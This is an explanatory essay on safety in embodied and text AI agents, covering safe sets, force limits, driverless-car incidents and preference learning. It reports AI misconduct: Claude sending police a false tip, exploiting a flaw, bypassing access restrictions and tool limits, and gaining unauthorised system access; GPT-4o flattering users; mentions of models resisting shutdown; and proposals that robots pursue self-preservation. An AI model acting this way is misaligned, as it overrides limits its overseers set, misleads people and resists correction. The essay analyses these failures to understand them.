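Stopping a robot can cause harm, though people often assume it is always a safe fallback. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a pan of hot oil past someone who presses the stop button. If the power goes off, the arm may drop the pan. If the joints lock, the pan stays above the person. The safest response is probably to move away and set the pan down, which requires the robot to keep working. Similarly, a drone falls if its motors stop, and it can hover only until its battery runs out.

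Control engineers handle this with the idea of a safe set, the states from which an agent can stay safe indefinitely. Tayal and Nambi give each state a margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative if something unsafe is happening and otherwise zero or more. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t)$$

$V(s)$ is the worst margin the agent will have if it follows the best available policy from $s$. The state is in the safe set if $V(s)$ is at least zero. For example, suppose a drone is above a crowd with one minute of battery left, two minutes from clear ground. Nothing unsafe is happening, so $\ell(s)$ is positive. But every policy ends with the drone coming down on people, so $V(s)$ is negative. The drone had to turn back at least a minute earlier, when a person watching would have seen no reason to intervene.

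Humanoid robots also have to balance. Agility Robotics presented its Digit 5 in September 2026 as a humanoid that can work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), it detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting makes sense because a humanoid that lost power could topple onto someone. Legged humanoids are also less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people, according to the article.

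Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but earlier models had to stay behind barriers, so we can learn little from those hours about robots working beside people. Even 65,000 hours among people without an injury would rule out only injury rates above about one per 22,000 hours. At that rate, a warehouse with 150 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would have about 14 injuries a year.

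A safe stop also depends on the robot obeying the command, and a few reports describe AI models resisting shutdown while controlling robots.

### Force limits, filters and constrained training

Engineers can make some mistakes less harmful by limiting how hard a robot pushes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robots against eight kinds of limit. One was a 200-newton ceiling on contact force, adapted from a standard for robots that work with people. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks on average, but broke at least one limit in 18 to 28% of runs. Some of these violations were minor, such as pushing a neighbouring object more than 5 mm.

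More skill didn't necessarily make the robots safer. In a set of kitchen tasks, nine policies had success rates from 32 to 82%, but the share of runs that stayed within the safety limits ranged only from 41 to 53%. The most successful policy ranked sixth for safety.

When a robot exceeded a force limit, it typically stayed above it for one control step on the tabletop tasks and four in the kitchen, which is at most a fifth of a second. The force seldom rose gradually beforehand, so there was little warning. A person can't intervene that quickly, so the robot's controller or hardware has to enforce the limit.

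Fan and colleagues also retrained one policy on 607 pairs of successful attempts, each made up of a safe and an unsafe attempt from the same starting position. The share of safe runs rose from 85% to about 91%, while the success rate fell by less than one percentage point. This suggests the robot could already have avoided some of the violations by working more gently, but nothing in its earlier training had favoured doing so.

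A force limit can't prevent every kind of harm. A robot can cut someone with a slow-moving knife or spill hot oil without pushing hard on anything. Fan and colleagues set no limits on closeness to people, heat or actual spills, and they warn that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate.

A runtime safety filter covers more kinds of danger. It sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and changes any it predicts will be unsafe. *VLSA* (2025) adds such a layer to existing VLAs without retraining them. It argues that when a policy is trained with safety penalties, safety remains a soft objective that the policy may trade against success. The filter can enforce a hard rule, but only for dangers it detects.

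Constrained training builds the limits into the policy itself. In *SafeVLA* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, training looks for

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b$$

where $J_r$ is the expected task reward, $J_c$ the expected total cost of safety violations and $b$ a limit. Training puts a price $\lambda$ on each violation and keeps adjusting it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - b)\right)$$

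The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty for violations changes. If the robot exceeds the limit, the penalty increases until the robot mostly avoids violations.

The robots worked in simulated homes with five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had just gone out of view, fragile objects, precariously placed objects and dangerous equipment. Safety costs were about 84% lower than with a leading method that trained only for task success, and the robots completed slightly more tasks. Robots often do damage when they can't complete a task, so it is encouraging that the average safety cost on impossible tasks was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the other method.

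But the constraint applies only to the average number of violations, so a limit of 2 per run would permit 200 violations in one run out of a hundred if the rest had none. Zhang and colleagues found that their method removed the most extreme runs, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this. It also counts every violation equally, whether the robot knocks down an egg or a knife.

Zhang and colleagues tested the robots on five more kinds of violation that GPT-4 had suggested, and the total cost fell from 11.1 to 0.5. The original rules already covered more than 95% of the violations in each new category, so the drop is little evidence that the robots had learned a general caution that would extend to dangers nobody had listed. The researchers demonstrated one pick-up task on hardware.

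ShieldVLA tries to avoid trading safety against success. It learns to estimate $V$ from camera images. Where the estimate says the robot is safe, training rewards only the task, and everywhere else it rewards only getting back to safety. Tayal and Nambi compared it with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, a runtime filter. In the table, the first number is the share of attempts that reached the goal without any violation, and the second is the average safety cost per attempt:

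| Simulated test | SafeVLA | VisionCBF filter | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car avoiding obstacles | 22%, 2.7 | 18%, 1.3 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Household robot going to a target | 59%, 1.8 | 24%, 1.2 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Household robot fetching an object | 34%, 9.0 | 18%, 6.3 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.5 |

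The filter had lower safety costs than SafeVLA in every test, but it succeeded without a violation less often in four of the five. ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA on both measures, but between a third and two thirds of its attempts still failed or involved a violation. Nobody has tested it on a physical robot. Its safety estimates come from a model that scores camera images, so they could miss what a learned visual reward misses, such as whether a pan is hot.

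### Irreversible acts by text agents

Text agents can do permanent damage too. Plaut and colleagues' examples of irreparable errors include discriminatory sentencing and serious cyberattacks, and neither requires a body. A coding agent with enough access can delete a database along with its backups. Developers can restore a deleted file if the agent couldn't reach every copy, but they can't undo the leak of a medical record. Saunders and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

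Testing in an exact copy of the software doesn't help with these acts, because the harm happens outside the software. Developers can test whether an agent's email program works by sending messages to a dummy account, but this won't show how a real customer would react to being told their insurance had been cancelled.

Text agents still have an advantage, because many of their irreversible acts go through a few recognisable commands, such as sending, paying, publishing and deleting. Developers can require approval for those and let the agent do everything else freely. An email can wait in an outbox for ten minutes with little harm. Robots have no comparable list of commands, because the same movement can be harmless or destructive depending on what is nearby, as when a robot reaches for a cup and knocks over a candle. And once a glass is falling, there is no time for someone to approve the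 robot's next move.

This advantage shrinks as text agents get more freedom. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can delete data without using an obvious delete command. If it requests approval hundreds of times a day, people may start approving requests without reading them. An agent that controls a chemical plant through software has the same problems as a robot, even if it outputs only text.

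### One robot or ten thousand

A robot's body limits the damage it can do, because a single robot can usually harm only what it can reach. A text agent can run as thousands of copies with the same faults, and each copy can affect people anywhere, so text agents are more dangerous by this measure.

The limit weakens when many robots run the same policy, as in the fleet experiments. Suppose a company has 10,000 household robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm on a given day. If the failures are independent, the company will see about one a day, and ten or more on the same day only about once in nine million days. If instead all the robots fail under the same condition, such as a faulty update, and that condition arises on one day in 10,000, the average harm is the same. But the company will go about 27 years, on average, without a failure and then have 10,000 on the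 same day.

Independent failures are much easier to learn from. After the first accident, the company can correct the policy on every other robot. In the example of ten unfamiliar actions, a company that tried them on one robot would lose only that robot, and could then prevent the rest from taking the fatal action. This may be acceptable if the action only destroys a machine, but not if it kills a person.

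Companies can reduce the risk of shared failures by updating a few robots first and waiting before they update the rest, as software companies do with new versions. This catches faults that appear quickly, but not those that depend on something none of the first robots encounters, such as the first hot day of the year. Stopping the whole fleet when such a fault appears would be sensible for robots that are folding laundry, but it could be dangerous if others are carrying hot pans.

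## What do driverless cars and chatbots show about finding and fixing failures?

Driverless cars are embodied agents that already work in public in large numbers. If physical failures are easier to notice and correct, people should find and fix the cars' failures sooner than chatbots'. Four well-documented cases don't follow this pattern. In these cases, how quickly people noticed a failure depended more on who was watching than on whether the agent had a body.

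### A car that misjudged its own crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump because it keeps the car from blocking traffic. Cruise later told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that its software had misclassified this crash as a side impact. This was a competence failure, because the car applied a reasonable rule in the wrong situation after it failed to detect that someone was underneath it.

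According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash. Cruise's representatives didn't mention it at those meetings. They planned to play a video that showed it instead, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it received the full footage 11 days after the crash. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

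Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how the software responds after a crash. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for omitting from its crash reports that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had not resumed driverless passenger service by then, so the software change never had a real test on public roads.

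The car's failure was obvious to anyone with the footage. The company caused the delay, and giving an agent a body does not prevent that kind of delay.

### How crash reports make a comparison possible

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because of an order the agency issued in June 2021. The order required companies to report crashes that happened while an automated driving system was running or within 30 seconds after it stopped. The resulting count didn't depend on what companies chose to publicise. Dividing it by miles driven gives a crash rate.

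Finding a fair human rate to compare it with is harder. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas the order covered even fairly small ones. Researchers therefore compare outcomes that both sets of records capture reasonably well, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and adjust for human crashes not reported to the police.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) did this in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo is the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars had driven those miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had:

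- 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse
- 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian
- 82% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist
- 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The differences are large, and chance doesn't plausibly explain them. But Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, and the human benchmark depends on several choices about how to adjust the police data. Serious crashes are also rare, so the first figure has a wide margin of error, and the cars had driven far too few miles to compare deaths. The results apply to Waymo's cars on the roads where it runs them, and provide little evidence about other companies' cars.

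A crash rate also doesn't separate competence from alignment. A car might avoid nearly every collision and still routinely do something that its designers and the law forbid, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that this feature conflicted with the stopping rule after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on while it was still displaying its signals because the software determined that they might be blocking it or another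 priority vehicle.

Waymo released the software widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case of the problem. In October, its engineers investigated why such events were becoming more common and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case. The company decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December, when every car already had the new software.

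Others had noticed too. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, and the school district had counted at least 19 since the school year began in August, according to Good Morning America. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened its investigation that October in response to a media report. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

None of these violations caused a collision. This is good evidence for one part of the optimistic claim, that minor incidents can reveal bad behaviour in the physical world before anyone gets hurt. They did so here partly because passing a school bus is illegal even when it causes no collision. If the law had punished only collisions, there might have been no cameras or citations to reveal the pattern.

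The fault seems to have been partly one of competence and partly one of alignment. The cars made bad predictions about whether they were in the way, but they also put getting out of the way above the requirement to stay put. Waymo's fix changed that priority. The feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the wrong priority may have been there all along, rarely triggered by the prediction system until a routine upgrade exposed it. Pessimists worry about this kind of hidden fault.

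### The violations after the fix

The problem appeared to return. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin officials pointed to at least three violations after the fix was complete. According to CBT News, a trade publication, the district counted five in November and another on 1 December, although some of the November violations may have happened before the car involved had received its update.

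Two more followed in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a school bus was picking up children in Austin, and a Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

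Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. The Waymo car had done better than their drivers until a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. This looks mainly like the assistant's mistake, combined with a competence failure, since the car couldn't answer the question by itself. It doesn't look like the wrong priority that Waymo had corrected in November. The NTSB's preliminary report, released in March 2026, did not determine the probable cause.

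A school bus camera records the same violation whether the original fault remains or a different one has caused it, so visible failures can show that something is still wrong without showing whether a fix has worked. Atlanta's figures suggest that the August software may not have been the only problem in 2025. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations there since May 2025. If any of them happened before 20 August, that software release can't have caused them.

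### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could tell that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and ended roughly five days after the release began.

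This was an alignment failure because the model was good at earning users' approval, which was a poor stand-in for what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Like the simulated shoppers in *RLHS*, users were judging answers before they knew how the advice would turn out.

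The tests before release had the same weakness. Automatic evaluations looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. The company relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The failure then became visible because so many people used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, puts the number at 500 million a week. Many of them saw the same new behaviour at once, and some shared striking examples online, so the failure could be noticed even if no single conversation was as obvious as a car passing a bus.

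OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when other measurements looked good. Restoring the old version removed the update's faults, but not the general tendency to flatter. OpenAI had been discussing this risk in GPT-4o for some time before April, and training on human approval can still reinforce the tendency.

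### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated test, the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page had a form for tips about the murder. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page did not describe the killer.

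The police did not know that they had received a false statement from an AI model. Their system had marked the notification as spam, and nobody forwarded the tip to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and stopped the test that day. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

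The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms, according to the company, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for the task, in which case it had no plan to mislead detectives. The false tip is still closer to an alignment failure than a competence failure, because the model filled in the form fluently and did something nobody wanted. A more skilled model with the same instructions might have written a more convincing tip.

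Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on its web tool. Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Those are also alignment failures, because Claude could have stopped instead.

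Other cases involved simpler mistakes. In one test, researchers told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Several times it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Claude apparently misunderstood the website while trying to follow the instruction. That makes this a competence failure, although the recipient would get the same unwanted form if Claude had disobeyed deliberately.

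Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company was also changing its training. Switching off the internet prevents the same harm in those tests but doesn't show whether the new training will change what Claude does when it has internet access.

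Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. The records had existed from the start, but an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some of the relevant ones. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts by computer, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

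### Harms that lawsuits allege

The most serious harms attributed to chatbots are still allegations. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits that November made similar claims, some about delusions.

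If the parents' account is right, a text agent's failure went uncorrected for months even though it was fully recorded. The boy died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so withdrawing that update couldn't have corrected whatever happened in his case.

The allegations don't settle whether the failure was one of alignment or competence, because the same transcript could fit either. It would be an alignment problem if the chatbot kept a distressed person talking because training rewarded engagement or agreement, and a competence problem if it lost track of warning signs in a very long conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

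### How the cases compare

| Case | Who noticed | Time to notice | Repair | Did it return? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise collision | Company staff | Hours; 11 days for California to get the full footage | Recall about five weeks after the crash | Unknown, because the service ended | Competence |
| Waymo and school buses | Waymo, bus cameras and the media | First known case about a week after wide release; cause found in October | Complete 56 days after the first known case | Yes, in at least one case for a different reason | Both |
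| Flattering ChatGPT | Users and OpenAI | About 3 days | Old version restored after about 5 days | The update was gone, but the general tendency remained | Alignment |
| False police tip | Anthropic, in old logs | 72 days | Test stopped the same day; training changes under way | Unknown | Mostly alignment |

The fastest full repair and the slowest detection both involved text agents. Anthropic took 24 times as long to find the false tip as OpenAI took to recognise the flattery, so whether an agent has a body isn't the main reason for the differences among these cases.

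Four cases can't show which kind of agent has its failures corrected sooner on average. The times aren't quite comparable, because the false tip came from a test that hardly anyone was watching, while the other three failures involved products in public use. The table also leaves out every failure that nobody has found. If chatbots' failures are harder to see, more of them will be missing, which would make text agents look better than they are.

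The repairs are a little easier to compare. OpenAI could restore a working version in a day. Waymo tested its fix, then spent 12 days installing it in stages, and that caution makes sense when a faulty update could kill someone. But both companies could correct every copy of the agent from one place. A fleet of cars has this advantage because the cars share software that their owner controls, not because they have bodies.

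### Bodies, laws and witnesses

The cars' failures were easy to find in large part because of institutions developed for human drivers. Austin's buses had cameras that record vehicles failing to stop for them, and Texas law already required vehicles to stop. NHTSA could demand crash reports, and recall rules required Waymo to submit a dated account of what went wrong. Anthropic's account of the false tip also gives useful detail, but the company chose what to leave out, including the names of the organisations involved, which it withheld partly at their request.

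A fine for each prohibited act gives a company much earlier feedback than a lawsuit over the act's consequences. Waymo received citations within days of the first known case, and nobody had to prove an injury. Austin's school district was also exploring legal action, according to Education Week. The families suing OpenAI have to show that a chatbot contributed to a particular harm, which takes years and may depend on records the company holds.

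Some of the difference does seem to come from embodiment. A driverless car is in a particular place, where strangers can film it, and its markings show whose it is. The Philadelphia police also had direct evidence of a failure, since the false tip was in their own records. But nothing in the text showed that an AI model had written it, and the form's contact details were blank. Having a body probably makes it easier to trace a failure to a particular agent, although companies could make text agents easier to trace by having them identify themselves.

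We could separate these influences better by comparing agents under the same rules. For example, a hospital that uses delivery robots and a scheduling chatbot could have the same inspectors review a random sample of each one's work and require staff to report every failure in the same way. If the inspectors still found the robots' failures sooner, embodiment would be a more convincing explanation.

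Failures may be harder to notice in household robots than in driverless cars. The robots will mostly work in private, without bus cameras or traffic police, and their owners may be the only witnesses. Unless someone collects reports, a manufacturer whose robots contaminate a hundred chopping boards might not connect the resulting stomach upsets, or even hear about them.

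## Can physical feedback teach a robot what people value?

Physical feedback can teach a robot some of what people value, mainly how they like a task done. People reveal such preferences when they push a robot's arm, switch the robot off or keep their vases unbroken. Intent and consent are much harder to learn this way, and a robot depends on language for them. It is unclear how much of what a model learns from text carries over when it controls a body.

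### A push on the arm

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug to a table. The person sitting there pushes the arm down, because the mug would break if it fell from that height. Many robots that work near people would give way to the push, then go back to the original path as soon as the person let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

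Their robot scores a path $\xi$ as $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. Here $\Phi(\xi)$ lists features of the path, such as the mug's height and its distance from the person, and the weights $\theta$ set how much each feature counts for or against it. The person knows the right weights and the robot doesn't. After a push, the robot bends its planned path $\xi_R$ smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, $\xi_H$, is its estimate of the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights:

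$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much one push changes the robot's weights. If the push lowers the height feature from 0.5 to 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 1, the weight on height falls by 0.2. The robot now favours lower paths and replans the rest of the trip.

The fleet robots learned from interventions mostly by copying movements. A correction that changes the weight a robot gives to a feature generalises, because the new weight applies wherever that feature is present. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that after someone corrects the robot to move closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second.

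The researchers tested the method on a real arm with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The robot tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, and participants pushed the arm to correct it. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their pushes than when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 and the other's at 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. The study shows that people can convey a preference by pushing. It doesn't test whether the robot could learn preferences that participants brought with them, because the researchers chose the objectives and showed participants the path to aim for.

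People also push imprecisely. If a push meant to lower the mug also pulls it towards the person, the update teaches the robot to come closer to people. To reduce this problem, Losey and colleagues change only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. With a simulated clumsy user, this cut the average number of time steps that needed correcting from 5.2 to 3.6. In a second study with people, this method worked better than the ordinary update when two features were wrong, but when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately.

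A robot can misinterpret even a precise push if it considers that push alone. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives the example of a robot holding a bag between two arms. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which brings it closer to the other arm, and the robot wrongly learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. The robot can avoid this mistake by interpreting the series of pushes as a whole.

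A more serious limit is that Bajcsy and colleagues gave the robot a list of features in advance. If the list includes height and distance from people but not heat or age, no number of pushes can teach the robot to keep hot tea away from a child in particular, and it would instead learn to keep every mug away from everyone.

### Switching a robot off

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options $C$, where each option $c$ leads to some robot behaviour $\psi(c)$. If $r$ is the reward the person has in mind, the probability of choosing $c$ is

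$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose someone switches off a robot carrying a tray towards some stairs, which leaves it where it is. The person could instead have done nothing and let it carry on. Say that stopping is worth 0 to the person, and that carrying on is equally likely to be worth −4 or +2. With $\beta = 1$, the person would press the switch 98% of the time if carrying on is worth −4, and 12% of the time if it is worth +2. The robot should therefore become 89% confident that carrying on would have been worse than stopping, and it can use this the next time it comes to the stairs.

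By the same formula, if a person does nothing, the robot becomes 98% confident that its plan was fine. This is only right if the person was watching and could reach the switch. If they were in another room, they didn't make a choice, so their inaction isn't evidence that they approved.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk. The robot isn't told which options a person was choosing between, so it may assume the wrong ones. If its model of people is wrong enough, it may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. They also note that letting users reshape the reward takes control away from designers, which may be desirable for a home robot but not for a driverless car.

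### The intact vase

The way people keep a room is also evidence of their preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

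The more often Alice has crossed the room, the more strongly an intact vase suggests that she is careful. Suppose a careless person has a 10% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing, and a careful person has a 0.1% chance. After 20 crossings, the vase is still intact with probability $0.9^{20} = 0.12$ for the careless person and $0.999^{20} = 0.98$ for the careful one. A robot that initially considered the two equally likely should now be 89% confident that Alice is careful. After one crossing, it should be only 53% confident, and if Alice never went near the vase, it has learned nothing about how careful she is.

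Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the room's current state $s_0$ most probable:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The robot then adds the inferred reward to its task reward. In a small grid world, it walked around the vase even though nobody had set a penalty for breaking it.

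A simpler precaution is to penalise the robot for changing anything, but this can lead it to do damage. In another test, a toy train ran around a track, and a robot with such a penalty immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. Shah and colleagues' robot left the train alone, because it could infer nothing from the train's position about what Alice wanted.

Their method failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. The robot concluded that the vase didn't matter and walked through it, which is consistent with the arithmetic for zero crossings. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to go around the vase. In a test with apple trees and a basket of picked apples, the robot inferred that it should pick more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, since a robot might do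 a job it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

The experiments were proofs of concept in which the algorithm was given an exact model of how the world worked and hand-written features, such as the number of broken vases. In a real home, a robot would have to work out which things people had arranged and which had just happened. A lamp may have stayed broken for a year because its owner can't afford to fix it, not because they want it that way.

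Text agents can use this kind of evidence too. A coding assistant can see how a team names its files and what it chooses to test. The assistant can often read the project's history, whereas a robot sees only the room's current state.

### A body that can be harmed

A robot could learn all of these preferences and still have a reward that ignores them. Some researchers think a vulnerable body could give it a reason to care. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of self-preservation. They draw on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their bodies in a condition compatible with life. They suggest that a machine with a similar process might acquire its own source of motivation and a way to evaluate its behaviour, much as animals do through feelings.

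Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, apply this to the treatment of others. They argue in *Science Robotics* that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or perform sympathy, which a sociopath can also do. In their view, preventing harm requires "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI". In Crable's article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio says that such an AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

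The supporting evidence comes from simple simulations. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) bases its simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent has access to food and can eat it or pass it to a partner. A run fails if either agent is low on energy for too long.

A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), compared several versions of the agent that had the food. When the agent could only observe its partner's energy, it didn't learn to keep both of them fed. It did learn this when its internal state was coupled to its partner's, so that the partner's hunger pushed its own state out of balance. With this coupling but no view of the partner's energy, the agent passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. When it could also observe the partner's energy, it was better at passing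 food when the partner needed it.

These results support Christov-Moore and colleagues' point that recognising a need isn't enough to make an agent act on it, but they don't show that vulnerability leads to concern for others. The agent with the food was always at risk of running out of energy itself, but it shared only after researchers linked its state to its partner's. The 2024 paper's analysis suggests that an agent motivated only by its own homeostasis will not share. People's long record of harming each other also suggests that concern for one's own body need not extend to anyone else.

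The coupling doesn't require a body either. In Crable's account, developers would designate certain internal variables as the system's "health", and they could do this in a chatbot. They would still have to decide whose welfare affects those variables and how to measure it, and a robot could learn to manipulate that measurement, as it could any other.

Self-preservation may also make a robot harder to correct. If being switched off counts as harm, the robot has a reason to prevent it. Crable makes the related point that threatening to shut an AI down for bad behaviour could encourage it to avoid detection.

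### What the sensors leave out

Someone giving CPR may press hard enough to break a patient's ribs, which would be assault in other circumstances. Part of the difference is physical, and a robot could detect it by checking for a pulse. But the patient may have refused resuscitation in writing years earlier, and a force sensor or a camera pointed at the patient can't detect that.

Suppose 95% of the residents of a care home are happy for a robot to lift them, and the other 5% have told the staff that they aren't. If nobody tells the robot who objects, it can't find out, even with sharper cameras. It can then either lift everyone and wrong the 5% who object, or lift nobody and be useless.

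Physical feedback can teach a robot some of what people value, because a resident who doesn't want to be lifted can push the robot away. But resistance doesn't reliably show whether the robot should stop, since a toddler will push away a toothbrush and an unconscious patient can't push away anything. Resistance also comes only after the robot has started.

Language is much better suited than physical feedback to teaching a robot what people value. A resident can refuse something in advance and explain why, and a nurse can add the refusal to the robot's instructions. The robot still has to work out what people mean. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so, so a robot that considers what else the person could have said will come closer to the intended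 meaning.

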